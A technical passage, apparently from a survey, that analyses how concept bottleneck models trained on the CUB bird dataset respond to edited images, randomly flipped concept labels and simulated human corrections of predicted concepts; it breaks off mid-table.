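Correlations between pairs of concepts understate the problem, however. With class-level labels, the species perfectly predicts all 112 concepts, so it can substitute for any of them as reliably as the torus did for the icosphere. To find out whether a model relies on species in this way, researchers need images of birds whose attributes differ from those usual for their species.

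### Birds with one attribute changed

Bader and colleagues built the SUB benchmark to test whether concept predictions follow what is visible in the image. It contains 38,400 generated images of CUB species, each with one attribute replaced, such as a cardinal with a spotted breast.

Image generators have trouble with such requests. When asked for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, the generator FLUX tends to produce an ordinary Blue Jay. FLUX starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two pictures from the same noise, one of the species with the new attribute and one of a bird on which the attribute is easy to draw. At each step, they compared FLUX's predictions of the noise to remove from the two pictures. Where the predictions were similar, they used the average for both pictures, and where the predictions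 differed most, they left them unchanged. They reduced this averaging as the pictures took shape, then discarded the second picture.

The team began with 33 species that a bird classifier always recognized in generated images, and 45 attributes that a vision-language model could identify reliably in CUB photographs, which gave 1,485 combinations of species and attribute. They generated 500 images for each combination and used the vision-language model to check whether the new attribute was there. They kept the 50 images on which the model was most confident, and dropped the combination if fewer than 50 passed. People then examined 40 images for each attribute, and the team removed unreliable attributes and combinations. This left 768 combinations with 32 attributes. In the human check, 98.9% of the labels were correct for the attributes that CBMs also use.

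Only 17 of the 32 attributes are among the 112 concepts of a standard CBM, so the results cover those 17. The table gives the share of images in which each model predicted the new attribute and the share in which it still predicted the one the team had removed.

| Model | Training labels | New attribute reported | Removed attribute reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | class-level | 40.8% | 48.4% |
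| Joint CBM | class-level | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| CEM | class-level | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| Independent CBM | image-level | 32.8% | 26.4% |
| Joint CBM | image-level | 27.1% | 32.9% |
| People | – | 94.0% | 3.2% |

Every model detected the new attribute in fewer than half of the images. The two CBMs with class-level labels predicted the old attribute more often than the new one, as we would expect if they recognized the species and predicted its usual attributes.

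### Is 50% the right chance level?

Bader and colleagues compare the models with a chance level of 50% and conclude that all of them do worse than random. A coin flip for each concept would detect the new attribute half the time, but it would also mark half of all other attributes as present, which no trained model does. A model that ignored the image and predicted "present" 20% of the time, the usual rate on CUB, would detect the new attribute in 20% of images. Most of the CBMs in the table are well above that chance level.

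Comparing the two columns does not require the 50% figure, because a model that ignores the image and answers "present" at one fixed rate scores the same in both, whatever the rate is. The difference between the columns is 91 percentage points for people and between −12 and +6 for the CBMs, so the CBMs show almost no sign of responding to the change.

The CEM, by contrast, reported the new attribute more than three times as often as the old one, a difference of 33 points, so its scores did follow the image to some extent. But this CEM is unusual. Its concept accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs was 81.3%, barely above the roughly 80% that always answering "absent" would achieve, whereas the CEM that Saralajew and colleagues trained reached 94.9%. A more typical CEM might do better or worse on SUB.

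Bader and colleagues also trained a separate CBM for each concept, which should prevent the prediction of one concept from relying on evidence for another. These models predicted the new attribute in 0.39% of images and never predicted the old one. Because they nearly always predicted "absent", the result doesn't show whether separate training helps.

The human score comes from an easier task. People chose the attribute they saw from a list, such as all the crown colors, while the CBMs' score for each concept had to exceed a fixed threshold. If SUB only compared the two attributes' scores, 50% would be the correct chance level, and a model would not be penalized for rarely scoring concepts above the threshold.

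### Why image-level training did not fix it

Training on image-level labels made the CBMs less likely to keep predicting the old attribute, but also less likely to predict the new one. For the independent CBM, the rate of predicting the old attribute fell from 48.4% to 26.4%, and the rate for the new one fell from 40.8% to 32.8%. On balance this is a small improvement, much less than one might hope for from labels that describe each photograph.

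One likely reason is that the Blue Jays in CUB have blue crowns no matter who labels the photographs, so a model can predict the crown's color almost as well from the rest of the bird as from the crown itself. Bader and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain too few combinations of attributes for a model to learn each one separately. Results from Raman and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained models on between 25% and 100% of the combinations in a dataset, and with more combinations, a concept's score varied less between images that had the same label for it.

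The threshold probably matters too. If workers divide their answers for a grayish wing among gray, white and brown, a model that has learned to predict their answers perfectly might give "gray wing" a score of 0.4, which counts as "absent". Consistent with this, models trained on the workers' stated confidence instead of yes-or-no labels detected the new attribute in only 6% to 13% of images. Nobody has tested how much each reason contributes.

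### Generated images as a confound

The CBMs were trained on photographs, but SUB consists of generated images, so some of the failures could come from the change in style rather than the new combinations. The bird classifier, also trained on CUB, correctly identified every unedited generated image of the 33 species, which shows that the change in style doesn't always cause errors. However, the team chose those species because the classifier made no mistakes on them. The published results don't include a direct check, which would be to test the CBMs on generated birds with no attribute changed.

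The edits also altered some birds too much. In the human check, 27 of the 33 species were recognizable in more than half of their images, and only 10 in more than 90%. If an edited Western Grebe no longer looks like one, a wrong answer can't show that the model relied on what it had learned about Western Grebes.

Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026), in *What You See Is What You Certify*, tested models on both SUB and FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds made of five parts, each with several variants. Every FunnyBirds class is a different combination of variants. They trained models on 40 of the 50 classes and tested them on the other 10, which combine familiar parts in new ways. The same program drew all the FunnyBirds images, so the style doesn't change between training and testing.

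A joint CBM identified each part with 94% to 99% accuracy on familiar classes. Its accuracy on new classes fell to 81% for wings, 77% for eyes, 72% for beaks and 26% for tails. Networks that saw only a crop of one part stayed at 98% or above, so the parts were not hard to recognize.

Ngo and colleagues then looked up the predicted parts in a table of all 50 classes and let the model name a class only if exactly one matched. The joint CBM named a class for 46% of the new birds and was wrong in 93% of those cases. In a repeat training run, 99.8% of its wrong answers were classes it had seen before. The CEM did no better, with 94% of its answers wrong.

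To test whether one part influenced the prediction for another, the team covered the first part and measured how often the model still wrongly gave the second part the variant that usually accompanies the first. With both parts visible, the joint CBM made this mistake in 12% to 16% of the cases where it was possible. Covering the first part lowered the rate by 5.5 percentage points on average. The cropped networks rarely made this mistake (0.1% to 0.3%), and covering the other part did not lower their rate. The influence of a single other part therefore explains some of the joint CBM's errors but not all of them.

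The labels also affected whether predictions followed the image. FunnyBirds leaves out one or more parts in 41% of its training images, but standard training still labels the missing parts with the class's usual variant, just as CUB's class-level labels describe a tail hidden behind a branch. When Ngo and colleagues trained the models only on visible parts, the share of wrong answers fell from 93% to 60% for the joint CBM, and from 33% to 6% for a set of networks that each predicted one part from the whole image. They also began to ignore predictions for parts that a separate detector could not find, so the better labels may explain only part of the improvement.

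## What happens to a model when more of its concept labels are wrong?

Researchers can measure how much a CBM depends on its labels by damaging a known share of them and training the model again. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this on CUB and found that species accuracy can collapse while concept accuracy still looks respectable. (Their study is separate from Park's work on latent class models.)

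### From 74% to 4%

Park and colleagues started from the class-level labels for the usual 112 concepts. They changed each training label from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, independently with probability γ. With γ = 0.1, a photograph has about 11 wrong labels on average, and two photographs of the same species no longer have the same labels.

The model consisted of an Inception-v3 concept predictor and a linear label predictor, trained independently. The table gives averages over three training runs. The number of wrong concepts is the concept error multiplied by 112.

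| Labels flipped | Task accuracy | Concept accuracy | Wrong concepts per photograph | Concept alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 96.5% | 3.9 | 84.3% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 91.6% | 9.4 | 71.8% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 16.3 | 58.4% |

Flipping 10% of the labels lowered task accuracy by 16.6 points. An ordinary species classifier would have lost no accuracy, because it doesn't use the concept labels. When 40% of the labels were flipped, task accuracy was also below 4% with two other image networks and with a two-layer label predictor. The same flips did less damage on a second dataset, of animal photographs.

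A concept accuracy of 85.4% is worse than it sounds, since always answering "absent" scores about 80% on these labels. The concept alignment score, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced with the CEM, is harder to satisfy in this way. For each concept, it sorts the test photographs into clusters according to the model's internal representation of that concept, and then checks how uniform the labels are within each cluster:

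homogeneity = 1 − H(C | Π) / H(C).

C is the concept's label, Π is the cluster a photograph belongs to, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is 1 if every cluster contains only one label and 0 if knowing the cluster does not reduce uncertainty about the label. The final score is the average of these results over all concepts and different numbers of clusters.

Suppose a concept is present in 20 of 100 photographs, and the photographs are split into two clusters. One cluster has 20 photographs, of which 18 have the concept, and the other has 80, of which 2 have it. Labelling the first cluster "present" and the second "absent" gives a concept accuracy of 96%, but the homogeneity is only 0.68. A model that puts all the photographs in one cluster and answers "absent" would have 80% accuracy and a homogeneity of 0. The alignment score therefore reflects damage that concept accuracy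 can miss, although it too depends on the class-level labels being right.

### Why a few wrong concepts cost so much

Even a model trained without added label errors gets about four of the 112 concepts wrong per photograph. Shin and colleagues grouped CUB photographs by the number of wrong concepts and found that a single mistake raises task error by 25%. They must mean percentage points, because the label predictor almost never errs when it receives the right class-level concepts. Part of the increase may come from other concepts, since a photograph with one wrong concept probably has several uncertain ones too.

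The mistakes must be concentrated in some photographs, because the model could hardly identify 74% of the birds if every photograph had four. They are most likely in the photographs where the model misclassifies the bird as another species and predicts that species' concepts. If all the mistakes were in the 25.7% of photographs that the model misclassifies, those photographs would average about 15 wrong concepts each.

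The noisy labels put many more photographs in this group. At 40% flips, the average photograph has 16 wrong concepts, about the same as the number of concepts that differ between two species a model might plausibly confuse. The label predictor gives no warning when this happens. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* points out that an ordinary linear predictor will still predict a class when its concepts are severely uncertain.

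When a concept is rare, flipping "present" and "absent" labels at the same rate also makes the "present" labels less reliable than the "absent" ones. Suppose a concept is present in 100 of 1,000 photographs. If we flip 10% of each kind of label, 90 "present" labels are still correct, but 90 of the 900 "absent" labels become "present". Half of the 180 photographs now labeled "present" don't have the concept. If we flip 40%, 60 "present" labels are correct and 360 are false, so about 86% are false.

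When a concept is present in 20% of photographs, the average on CUB, flipping 10% of its labels makes 31% of the "present" labels false. The false share rises to 50% when 20% of labels are flipped and 73% when 40% are. The workers' real answers resemble the 20% case, since about 46% of the concepts they marked as present contradict the class-level label, according to the rough breakdown of image-level labels given earlier.

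### Which concepts suffer most?

The model's accuracy fell more on some concepts than on others, even though the label flips were spread equally across them. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy drops by more than the average over all 112 concepts. By this definition, 26 concepts (about 23%) are susceptible.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy on susceptible concepts | Accuracy on the others |
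|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66.5% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 39.6% | 98.6% |

When 40% of the concept labels are flipped, these 26 concepts account for nearly all of the 16 mistakes per photograph. They also matter most for naming the bird. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights in a label predictor trained on clean labels were all among the susceptible ones. If the five were chosen at random from the 112 concepts, we would expect this in fewer than one of the 200 species.

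Some concepts may be more susceptible because they are rare and the noise obscures them, as Park and colleagues suggest. In the clean data most concepts are rare and a few are common, but when 40% of labels are flipped, nearly every concept is labeled "present" in around 2,000 training photographs, so the labels of a rare concept look much like those of a common one. Park and colleagues also suggest that susceptible concepts are more ambiguous in meaning, but this is hard to reconcile with the experiment, because labels were flipped at random, regardless of what the concepts mean.

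The accuracies in the table also look like those of a model that has drifted toward answering "absent". Such a model does very well on absent concepts and badly on present ones, and the share of susceptible concepts (23%) is close to the share of "present" labels (20%). This drift would explain the overlap with the largest weights, because a concept that only a few species have is strong evidence for those species when it is present. But the published figures don't separate present from absent concepts, so this is a guess.

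The study may have attached some concept names to the wrong concepts. Its examples include "orange upper tail" and "blue upperparts", but neither is among the 112 attributes that Koh and colleagues kept. The percentages don't depend on the names.

### Wrong concepts compared with wrong species names

In another experiment, Park and colleagues replaced each training photograph's species label, with probability γ, with another species chosen at random. The wrong species labels did little harm, and flipping only the concept labels lowered task accuracy almost as much as corrupting both. Their explanation is that the linear label predictor is too simple to memorize wrong species names, and that predicting the concepts is harder.

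The comparison favors species names for a simpler reason. Suppose a species has 30 training photographs, all with the same concept labels. If 40% get a wrong species name, 18 keep the right one and the other 12 names are scattered over 199 species, so the right name is still by far the most common. A concept label has only two possible values, so if 40% of the labels for one concept are flipped, 18 photographs have the right value and 12 share the same wrong one. Each photograph also has only one species name but 112 concept labels, about 45 of which are wrong at that rate.

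*Measuring What Matters* (2026) found the same tolerance for wrong class labels on artificial images. The task was to predict whether boards of handwritten digits satisfied a known rule. With 30% of the class labels wrong, a CBM lost about five points of accuracy and an ordinary network lost about twenty. A CBM that used the known rule instead of a learned label predictor lost no accuracy. A bottleneck can therefore be an advantage when only the class labels are noisy.

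Koh and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion mathematically for a much simpler problem than classifying bird photographs. The input is d normally distributed numbers. Each of k concepts is a weighted sum of these numbers plus random noise with variance σ_C², and the target is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². They compared an independent bottleneck, built from two linear regressions fitted on separate data, with a standard model that predicts the target directly from the input with one regression.

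A model's excess error is the difference between its mean squared error and that of the best possible prediction from the input. As the number of training examples grows without limit,

excess error of bottleneck / excess error of standard model ≤ ((k/d) · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

The noisier the concepts are relative to the target, the less a bottleneck is guaranteed to reduce excess error. Suppose there are 20 times as many inputs as concepts, so k/d = 0.05. If the target noise has nine times the variance of the concept noise, the bound is 0.145, meaning that the bottleneck has at most about a seventh of the standard model's excess error. The bound rises to 0.525 when the variances are equal, and to 0.905 when the concept noise has nine times the variance of the target noise.

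If there are no more concepts than inputs, the bound never exceeds 1, so noise could erase the bottleneck's advantage but never make it worse than the standard model. On CUB, noise did make it worse. The results differ because the formula describes noise that changes the concept itself, and the target with it, which also hurts the standard model's performance. Flipping a CUB label changes only the annotation, not the bird or its species.

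We can add such recording errors, with variance σ_L², to the same problem. The regression from recorded concepts to target then makes every weight too small, by the factor

(σ_X² + σ_C²) / (σ_X² + σ_C² + σ_L²),

where σ_X² is the variance of each input. If the recording errors vary as much as the concepts do, the weights are half their correct size, however many examples we collect. The standard model's excess error keeps shrinking toward zero as the data grow, so the ratio of the two has no upper limit.

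### The training scheme changes the result

This weakness arises in independent training, where the label predictor learns from the recorded labels. In sequential training, the label predictor learns from the concept predictor's output, which averages over many photographs and so smooths out some of the errors. Park and colleagues compared all three training schemes on CUB. All values are percentages.

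| Labels flipped | Task accuracy, independent | Task accuracy, sequential | Task accuracy, joint | Concept accuracy, independent and sequential | Concept accuracy, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.7 | 66.6 | 75.2 | 93.8 | 85.9 |
| 20% | 50.4 | 59.3 | 69.2 | 91.6 | 78.4 |
| 30% | 23.3 | 47.0 | 59.8 | 89.1 | 67.6 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 6.1 | 50.1 | 85.4 | 57.3 |

The independent and sequential models have the same concept predictor, so any difference between them comes from the label predictor. With 30% of the concept labels flipped, sequential training doubles the task accuracy of independent training. At 40% it hardly helps, which suggests that the concept scores then contain little usable information about the species. The flips also harm the label predictor, since the independent model trained with 40% flips classifies only 53.1% of the birds correctly even when given the correct value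 of every concept.

A jointly trained CBM still identifies half of the birds correctly when 40% of the concept labels are flipped, so the drop to 4% doesn't apply to every CBM. It can do this because the species labels are correct and joint training lets them influence the concept scores. But its concept accuracy is 57.3%, far below what always answering "absent" would achieve. A user would see a fairly accurate model that displays concepts only slightly more accurate than random guesses.

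The joint model's concept accuracy is always a few points below the share of labels left unflipped (90%, 80%, 70% and 60%). The network may memorize individual training labels, including the flipped ones, and repeat them for birds that look similar. A nearly perfect model would also get such scores if the test labels had been flipped, and the drop would then not measure damage to the concepts. Flipped test labels can't explain the independent model's result, because it could not have reached 85.4% on test labels with 40% random flips.

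### A second vote would undo most of the flips

Park and colleagues added their noise to labels that had already been through a majority vote. CUB has 5,994 training photographs, or about 30 per species, and before the flips all 30 had the same value for each concept. Anyone who suspected random errors could simply vote again. The vote goes wrong only if more than half of the 30 labels have flipped:

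P(wrong) = the sum over j from 16 to 30 of (30 choose j) · γʲ · (1 − γ)³⁰⁻ʲ.

For γ = 0.2 this is about 0.005%, and for γ = 0.4 it is 9.7%. A tie of 15 to 15 gives "absent" under the rule of Koh and colleagues, so concepts that should be present have a higher risk, of 0.02% and 17.5%. Since about 80% of the labels are "absent", the overall results are:

| Labels flipped | Wrong after a second vote | Wrong entries in all 200 species lists (of 22,400) |
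|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.009% | about 2 |
| 40% | 11.3% | about 2,500 |

With 20% of the labels flipped, the vote would restore the original labels almost perfectly and recover the 24 points of lost task accuracy. With 40% flipped, it would correct about 84% of the flipped labels but also change about 8% of the labels that had not been flipped.

Even the 11% of labels still wrong after the vote would probably do little harm to task accuracy. The vote would give every training photograph of a species the same labels, so each species would still have its own list, with about 13 wrong entries. A CBM could learn these lists and name the birds from them about as well as before.

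This objection applies to class-level labels. In the knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues used, two knees with the same arthritis grade can differ in their bone spurs, so a vote would erase correct information. Random flips are a more reasonable model of careless labeling for such data than for CUB, where they are the one type of error that the standard processing already removes well.

### Errors that follow a pattern

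The errors that remain after a vote are those that many people make in the same way, such as avoiding the word "buff" or using several different color names for a reddish belly.

Some experiments make the noise more realistic by confusing related concepts. In one test by Park and colleagues, the errors stayed within groups such as wing color. In another, each error also affected the next concept on the list. Both kinds of error reduced accuracy about as much as independent flips, with slightly larger losses in concept accuracy at 40% noise.

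Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, also altered labels within groups, as when a worker calls a red wing brown because of the lighting. They trained their models jointly. They report the AUC instead of concept accuracy. The AUC is the chance that a photograph with a concept gets a higher score for it than one without, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows their results with the standard training loss.

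| Groups altered | CBM task accuracy | CBM concept AUC | CEM task accuracy | CEM concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.3% | 0.94 | 80.0% | 0.95 |
| 10% | 74.1% | 0.91 | 72.8% | 0.89 |
| 20% | 71.9% | 0.85 | 67.4% | 0.80 |
| 40% | 68.2% | 0.65 | 66.7% | 0.61 |

With 40% of the groups altered, the CBM loses only seven points of task accuracy, but its concept scores lose most of their ability to distinguish present concepts from absent ones. The percentage of groups altered isn't directly comparable with the earlier percentages. If each altered group swaps one option for another, altering 40% of 28 groups produces about 22 wrong labels per photograph, the same number as flipping 20% of the labels independently.

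When the wrong labels are confusions between similar colors, the CEM loses 13 points, more than the CBM. Penaloza and colleagues found the CEM much more resilient than the CBM when labels were flipped independently, so a robustness ranking based on random flips may not hold for this kind of error.

The same team also used CUB's certainty scores to set how many labels to flip, assuming that doubtful answers are wrong more often. They flipped 10% of the labels rated "definitely", 20% of those rated "probably", 30% of the guesses and 40% of the labels for parts that weren't visible. The CBM's task accuracy fell by two points to 73.3%, and its AUC fell to 0.88.

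They add that standard training creates some wrong labels even when the original labels are perfect. It crops photographs at random to give the network more variety, and a crop can cut off the part that a label describes.

For parts that nobody can see, having no label would probably be better than the 0 or 1 in CUB's files. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026), which studies training on data held by several separate organizations, finds that wrong labels are more harmful overall than missing ones. On one of its datasets, removing 90% of the concept labels left task accuracy essentially unchanged and lowered concept accuracy by 1.8 points. According to the paper, wrong labels do more harm because they contradict the correct ones, whereas missing labels only leave less to learn from.

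These artificial errors vary at random from one photograph to the next. One experiment by Park and colleagues comes close to testing errors that are the same for a whole species. They asked ChatGPT which of the CUB concepts each species has, and trained a CBM on its answers. The answers agreed with the usual labels only 21.8% of the time. This figure probably counts only concepts marked as present, since marking every concept absent would match about 80% of all labels. Yet the CBM reached a task accuracy of 68.5%, only 5.8 points lower than with the usual labels. Flipping 10% of the labels at random had lowered accuracy by almost three times as much.

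A CBM can thus classify bird species accurately from inaccurate concept labels, as long as every photograph of a species has the same labels. Random flips make labels differ between photographs of the same species, so they lower task accuracy sharply and are easy to notice. An error shared by all photographs of a species doesn't lower task accuracy, and it doesn't lower concept accuracy either if the test labels contain the same error.

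## Can people correct the model's concepts when the labels are unreliable?

Most tests of human correction on CUB use a program in place of a person. The program replaces some of a model's predicted concepts with stored labels, recomputes the species and counts how many more birds the model gets right. Accuracy rises steeply, but this is weaker evidence that people can correct these models than it seems, because the stored labels are the class-level ones. The corrections therefore come from the attribute list for the bird's true species rather than from the photograph.

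### How the simulation works

Koh and colleagues designed the procedure. For each test photograph, the program picks one of the 28 attribute groups at random, such as wing color, and replaces every concept in it at once. A person who looks at a wing would name its color, not answer a separate yes-or-no question about each one. If S is the set of concepts replaced so far, the new prediction is

ŷ = f(c̃), with c̃ⱼ = cⱼ for the concepts in S and c̃ⱼ = ĉⱼ for the others,

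where cⱼ is the class-level label and ĉⱼ is the model's own prediction. The program then moves on to another group, and the result is a curve of task error against the number of groups replaced.

In an independently trained CBM, the replacement value is 0 or 1. Sequential and joint CBMs can't use these values because their label predictors receive raw scores, and a probability of 1 would correspond to an infinite score. Koh and colleagues therefore set the score to the 95th percentile of that concept's scores over the training data if the label was "present", and to the 5th percentile if it was "absent".

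Correcting a concept to "present" by setting its score to the 95th percentile works poorly for rare concepts. The rarest of the 112 concepts each belong to 10 of the 200 species, or about 5% of the photographs. Even if the model ranks all of these photographs above the rest, the 95th percentile falls at the border between the two groups. The correction then assigns a borderline score, which lowers the score of any photograph that already had a high one.

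Koh and colleagues called the percentiles ad hoc and suspected that they partly explained why corrections helped sequential and joint models less than independent ones. A joint model that passed probabilities to the label predictor responded better to correction, although it was less accurate before correction. Another likely reason for the smaller benefit is that only the independent model's label predictor learns from the same zeros and ones that the simulated expert supplies.

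### An expert who already knows the species

Once the program has replaced all 112 concepts, f receives the correct species' complete list of concept values. In independent training, f learned to predict the species from exactly this list. As expected, correcting every concept reduced the task error to 0% in the CUB experiments of Shin and colleagues.

Someone who could only describe the photograph would do far worse. The best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained on the workers' answers for these 112 concepts reached 37.5% accuracy. Replacing every predicted concept with a worker's answer could therefore make a good CBM less accurate.

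An experiment by Shin and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained CBMs on CUB without the majority vote and also took the corrections from the unvoted labels. Correcting concepts at random, or starting with the most uncertain ones, did not lower the task error. Correcting the concept with the largest error first did lower it, but by less than with class-level labels, and the error began to rise again after about ten corrections. A plausible reason is that the model's score for an attribute draws on many workers' answers about similar birds, and each correction replaces that score with a single worker's yes or no.

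We can also estimate how much the class-level expert gives away. Identifying the species takes about 7.6 bits of information, and a yes-or-no answer about a concept that 20% of species have provides

−0.2 · log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 · log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.72 bits.

If the answers gave no overlapping information, 11 would be enough to identify the species without a photograph. A correction curve on CUB therefore partly measures how quickly a series of error-free answers narrows down the species.

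The knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues used are a fairer test, since their labels describe individual knees and mostly come from a single radiologist. Replacing two of the ten concepts reduced the model's typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a four-level scale of arthritis severity. These labels still partly reveal the severity, because radiologists did not assess most of the findings for patients whose knees never reached a certain grade, and the processed data record those findings as absent.

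Shin and colleagues found that correcting every concept for photographs of skin disease still left an error of about 29%. Corrections increased the error of the sequential and joint models. The researchers suspect that the available concepts don't contain enough information for the diagnosis.

Newer work still bases corrections on the true class. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model that classifies an image from a written caption. To simulate human intervention, the program adds the correct class's top-ranked concept to the caption, without anyone checking whether the concept is visible in the image. This raises accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the classes the model most often gets wrong.

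### Which concepts should a person check first?

Shin and colleagues found that halving the task error on CUB took 43 corrections when they chose concepts at random, but only 12 when they started with the concepts the model was least certain about. After 20 corrections, the error had fallen by less than 4 percentage points with random selection and by more than 16 with uncertainty-based selection.

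Choosing concepts at random is slow because most corrections change nothing. A typical CBM gets about four of the 112 concepts wrong per photograph, and the program counts a replacement as a correction even if the prediction was already right. 43 random replacements cover only 38% of the concepts, so on average they find only 38% of the mistakes. Concepts with scores near 0.5 are much more likely to be wrong than concepts chosen at random.

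Shin and colleagues compared several ways of choosing:

| Strategy | Concept to correct first |
|---|---|
| Random | any |
| Uncertainty | the one with a predicted probability closest to 0.5 |
| Contribution | the one with the largest total influence on the species scores |
| Expected change | the one whose correction would probably change the species probabilities most |
| Expected certainty | the one whose correction would probably make the species prediction most certain |
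| Largest error | the one furthest from its label |

The last strategy does very well but can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the right answers in advance. The others nearly always beat random choice on independently trained models. But the ranking depends on the training scheme, and "expected certainty" did worse than random choice on sequential and joint models.

*Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes another strategy, which uses decision trees as the label predictor and ranks the concepts on each example's path through the trees. In one case, a model rated a review wrongly because it gave too much weight to a concept that the review didn't mention. The strategy ranked that concept first, and correcting it alone fixed the rating.

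A person would save less work than the difference between 12 and 43 suggests. Shin and colleagues estimated the time per correction by dividing the time workers had spent on a question by the number of options, which gives about 0.7 seconds per concept. But a person has to find the wing and look at it whether the question concerns one color or all of them. When the program replaced whole groups, it halved the error after 7 of the 28 groups if it chose them by uncertainty, and after 11 if it chose them at random. Wah and colleagues measured 7.64 seconds per question, so the corrections would take about 53 seconds per photograph instead of 84.

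Collins and colleagues also note that people may struggle with the concepts the model is uncertain about. If a score is near 0.5 because a branch hides the tail, asking a person about the tail wastes a question. The simulated expert always knows the answer, so the simulation can't show this problem.

### What happens when the part is hidden

Koh and colleagues used CUB's visibility information to avoid correcting hidden parts. Their main text describes replacing only visible concepts, which would leave the model's predictions for hidden parts unchanged. Their appendix describes a different rule that sets every concept of a hidden part to 0, whatever the class-level label is.

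The second rule treats a concept that isn't visible as absent. Shin and colleagues tested the effect on CUB photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly. Corrections should change nothing here, but the task error kept rising as the program made more corrections, to more than seven times its original level. The original error was probably small, because the label predictor rarely fails when all the concepts are right, so most predictions may still have been correct.

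Their example is a black tern whose wing is out of view. The class-level label for "black wing" is "present", and f has learned to associate it with this species. If the concept predictor has given "black wing" a high score, perhaps because the rest of the bird looks like a black tern, the program changes that score to 0, along with the scores for all other wing colors. f then receives a description of a bird whose wings have no color. That description fits no tern, so the prediction can move to another species.

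A real user could easily make the same mistake. Someone who sees "black wing: present" next to a photograph where the wing isn't visible may switch the concept off. That correction is reasonable if the concept describes the photograph but harmful if it describes the species. The interface would need a "can't tell" option that leaves the prediction unchanged, and even then the score would still be a guess based on other parts of the bird.

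Correcting only the concepts labeled as present in an image can also turn right predictions into wrong ones. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test of this on all CUB test photographs, in which moderate edits raised accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2%. The edits fixed 61% of the wrong predictions (about 830) but made 10% of the right ones wrong (about 440).

### What does "probably" mean?

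Collins and colleagues replaced the all-knowing expert with the workers' own answers and certainty scores. A CBM or CEM can take a probability as a correction, so they first turned scores such as "probably" into numbers. If a worker ticked "black" for the belly and chose "probably", treating "probably" as 70% sets black to 0.7 and every other color to 0.3. The number they chose affected how well corrections worked in a CEM, sometimes greatly.

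Interpreting a worker's doubt also requires deciding which options it applies to. If the worker's chosen belly color gets a probability of 0.7, spreading the doubt over all six belly colors among the 112 concepts gives the other five 0.3 each. This implies that the belly has 0.7 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.2 colors on average, although the worker may have hesitated between only two. Collins and colleagues call this broad uncertainty, as opposed to narrow uncertainty, which covers only the options the worker hesitated between. Treating doubt as broad made corrections substantially less useful.

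A CEM trained on labels of zero and one probably handles intermediate values badly because it rarely uses them in training. A correction of 0.3 mixes 30% of the "present" vector into the input, and doing this across a whole group gives f an input in which several contradictory colors are all somewhat likely. Training on uncertain labels made the models handle uncertain corrections better, but too much uncertainty in training was harmful.

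Corrections worked much better when Collins and colleagues averaged the workers' answers over all birds of a species. Some of this gain comes from removing careless answers. But the average also describes the species, so it restores much of the class-level expert's advantage.

They then used the more detailed answers in CUB-S. Some of these answers corrected a wrong species prediction, and others made a correct one wrong. This happened even with a selection strategy that approximates perfect foresight by asking for the answer that will help most. CUB-S contains many difficult photographs, so the results may be worse than they would be on ordinary ones. A correct answer can also make the prediction worse, as with the black terns whose underparts are white.

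### Correcting a model that learned from wrong labels

So far, the label predictor has learned from clean class-level labels. Park and colleagues also corrected CBMs they had trained on randomly flipped concept labels, using the original, unflipped labels for the corrections. The table shows task accuracy on CUB.

| Training labels flipped | No corrections | 10 random concepts | 10 most uncertain concepts | All 112 concepts |
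|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 76.8% | 87.0% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 62.1% | 82.0% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 6.3% | 10.7% | 53.1% |

In the first row, ten uncertainty-based corrections nearly halve the error, which agrees with the results of Shin and colleagues. In the second row, ten such corrections make the damaged model more accurate than the clean model is without corrections. With 40% of the labels flipped, the model doesn't reach that accuracy even when every concept is corrected.

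The last column measures the label predictor alone, because no prediction from the concept predictor remains. It falls from 99.8% to 53.1%, which shows that wrong training labels also make the model worse at using correct concepts. For Le Conte's Sparrow, the concepts that mattered most in the clean model had lost much of their weight when 40% of the concept labels were flipped, and irrelevant concepts had gained large weights. A user can change the concept values but not these weights.

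Park and colleagues also supplied some wrong corrections on purpose. The model trained on clean labels lost little accuracy from a few mistakes, whereas models trained on noisy labels lost much more. A project with unreliable labels could also get wrong corrections, since the people correcting the model may be no more accurate than those who labeled its training data.

### A model that expects some answers to be wrong

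Park's latent class CBM can update other concepts after a user corrects one because it sorts birds into unnamed groups, called latent classes, each with a typical combination of concepts. When a user says the wings are black, groups of mostly black birds become more likely, and so do a black crown and a black throat.

The same mechanism can cope with mistakes. Let p be the probability that a bird in a certain group has black wings, and ε the probability that the user answers wrongly. The user then says "black" with probability

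(1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p).

Suppose 99% of the birds in one group have black wings, but only 1% in another do. A user looking at a bird from the first group mistakenly says that its wings aren't black. If the model treats the answer as certain, the odds shift 99 to 1 toward the wrong group. If the model instead allows for 20% of answers being wrong, the probability of a "not black" answer is 0.206 for the first group and 0.794 for the second, so the odds shift by less than 4 to 1. Two correct answers about concepts that separate the groups about as well would then outweigh the mistake.

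To test this on CUB, Park flipped 20% of the simulated expert's answers at random. The measure is task accuracy averaged over all steps of the correction process, from no corrections to all 112, starting with the most uncertain concepts. The stochastic CBM in the table is an earlier design in which correcting one concept can also change others.

| Model | Trusts every answer | Allows for 20% wrong answers |
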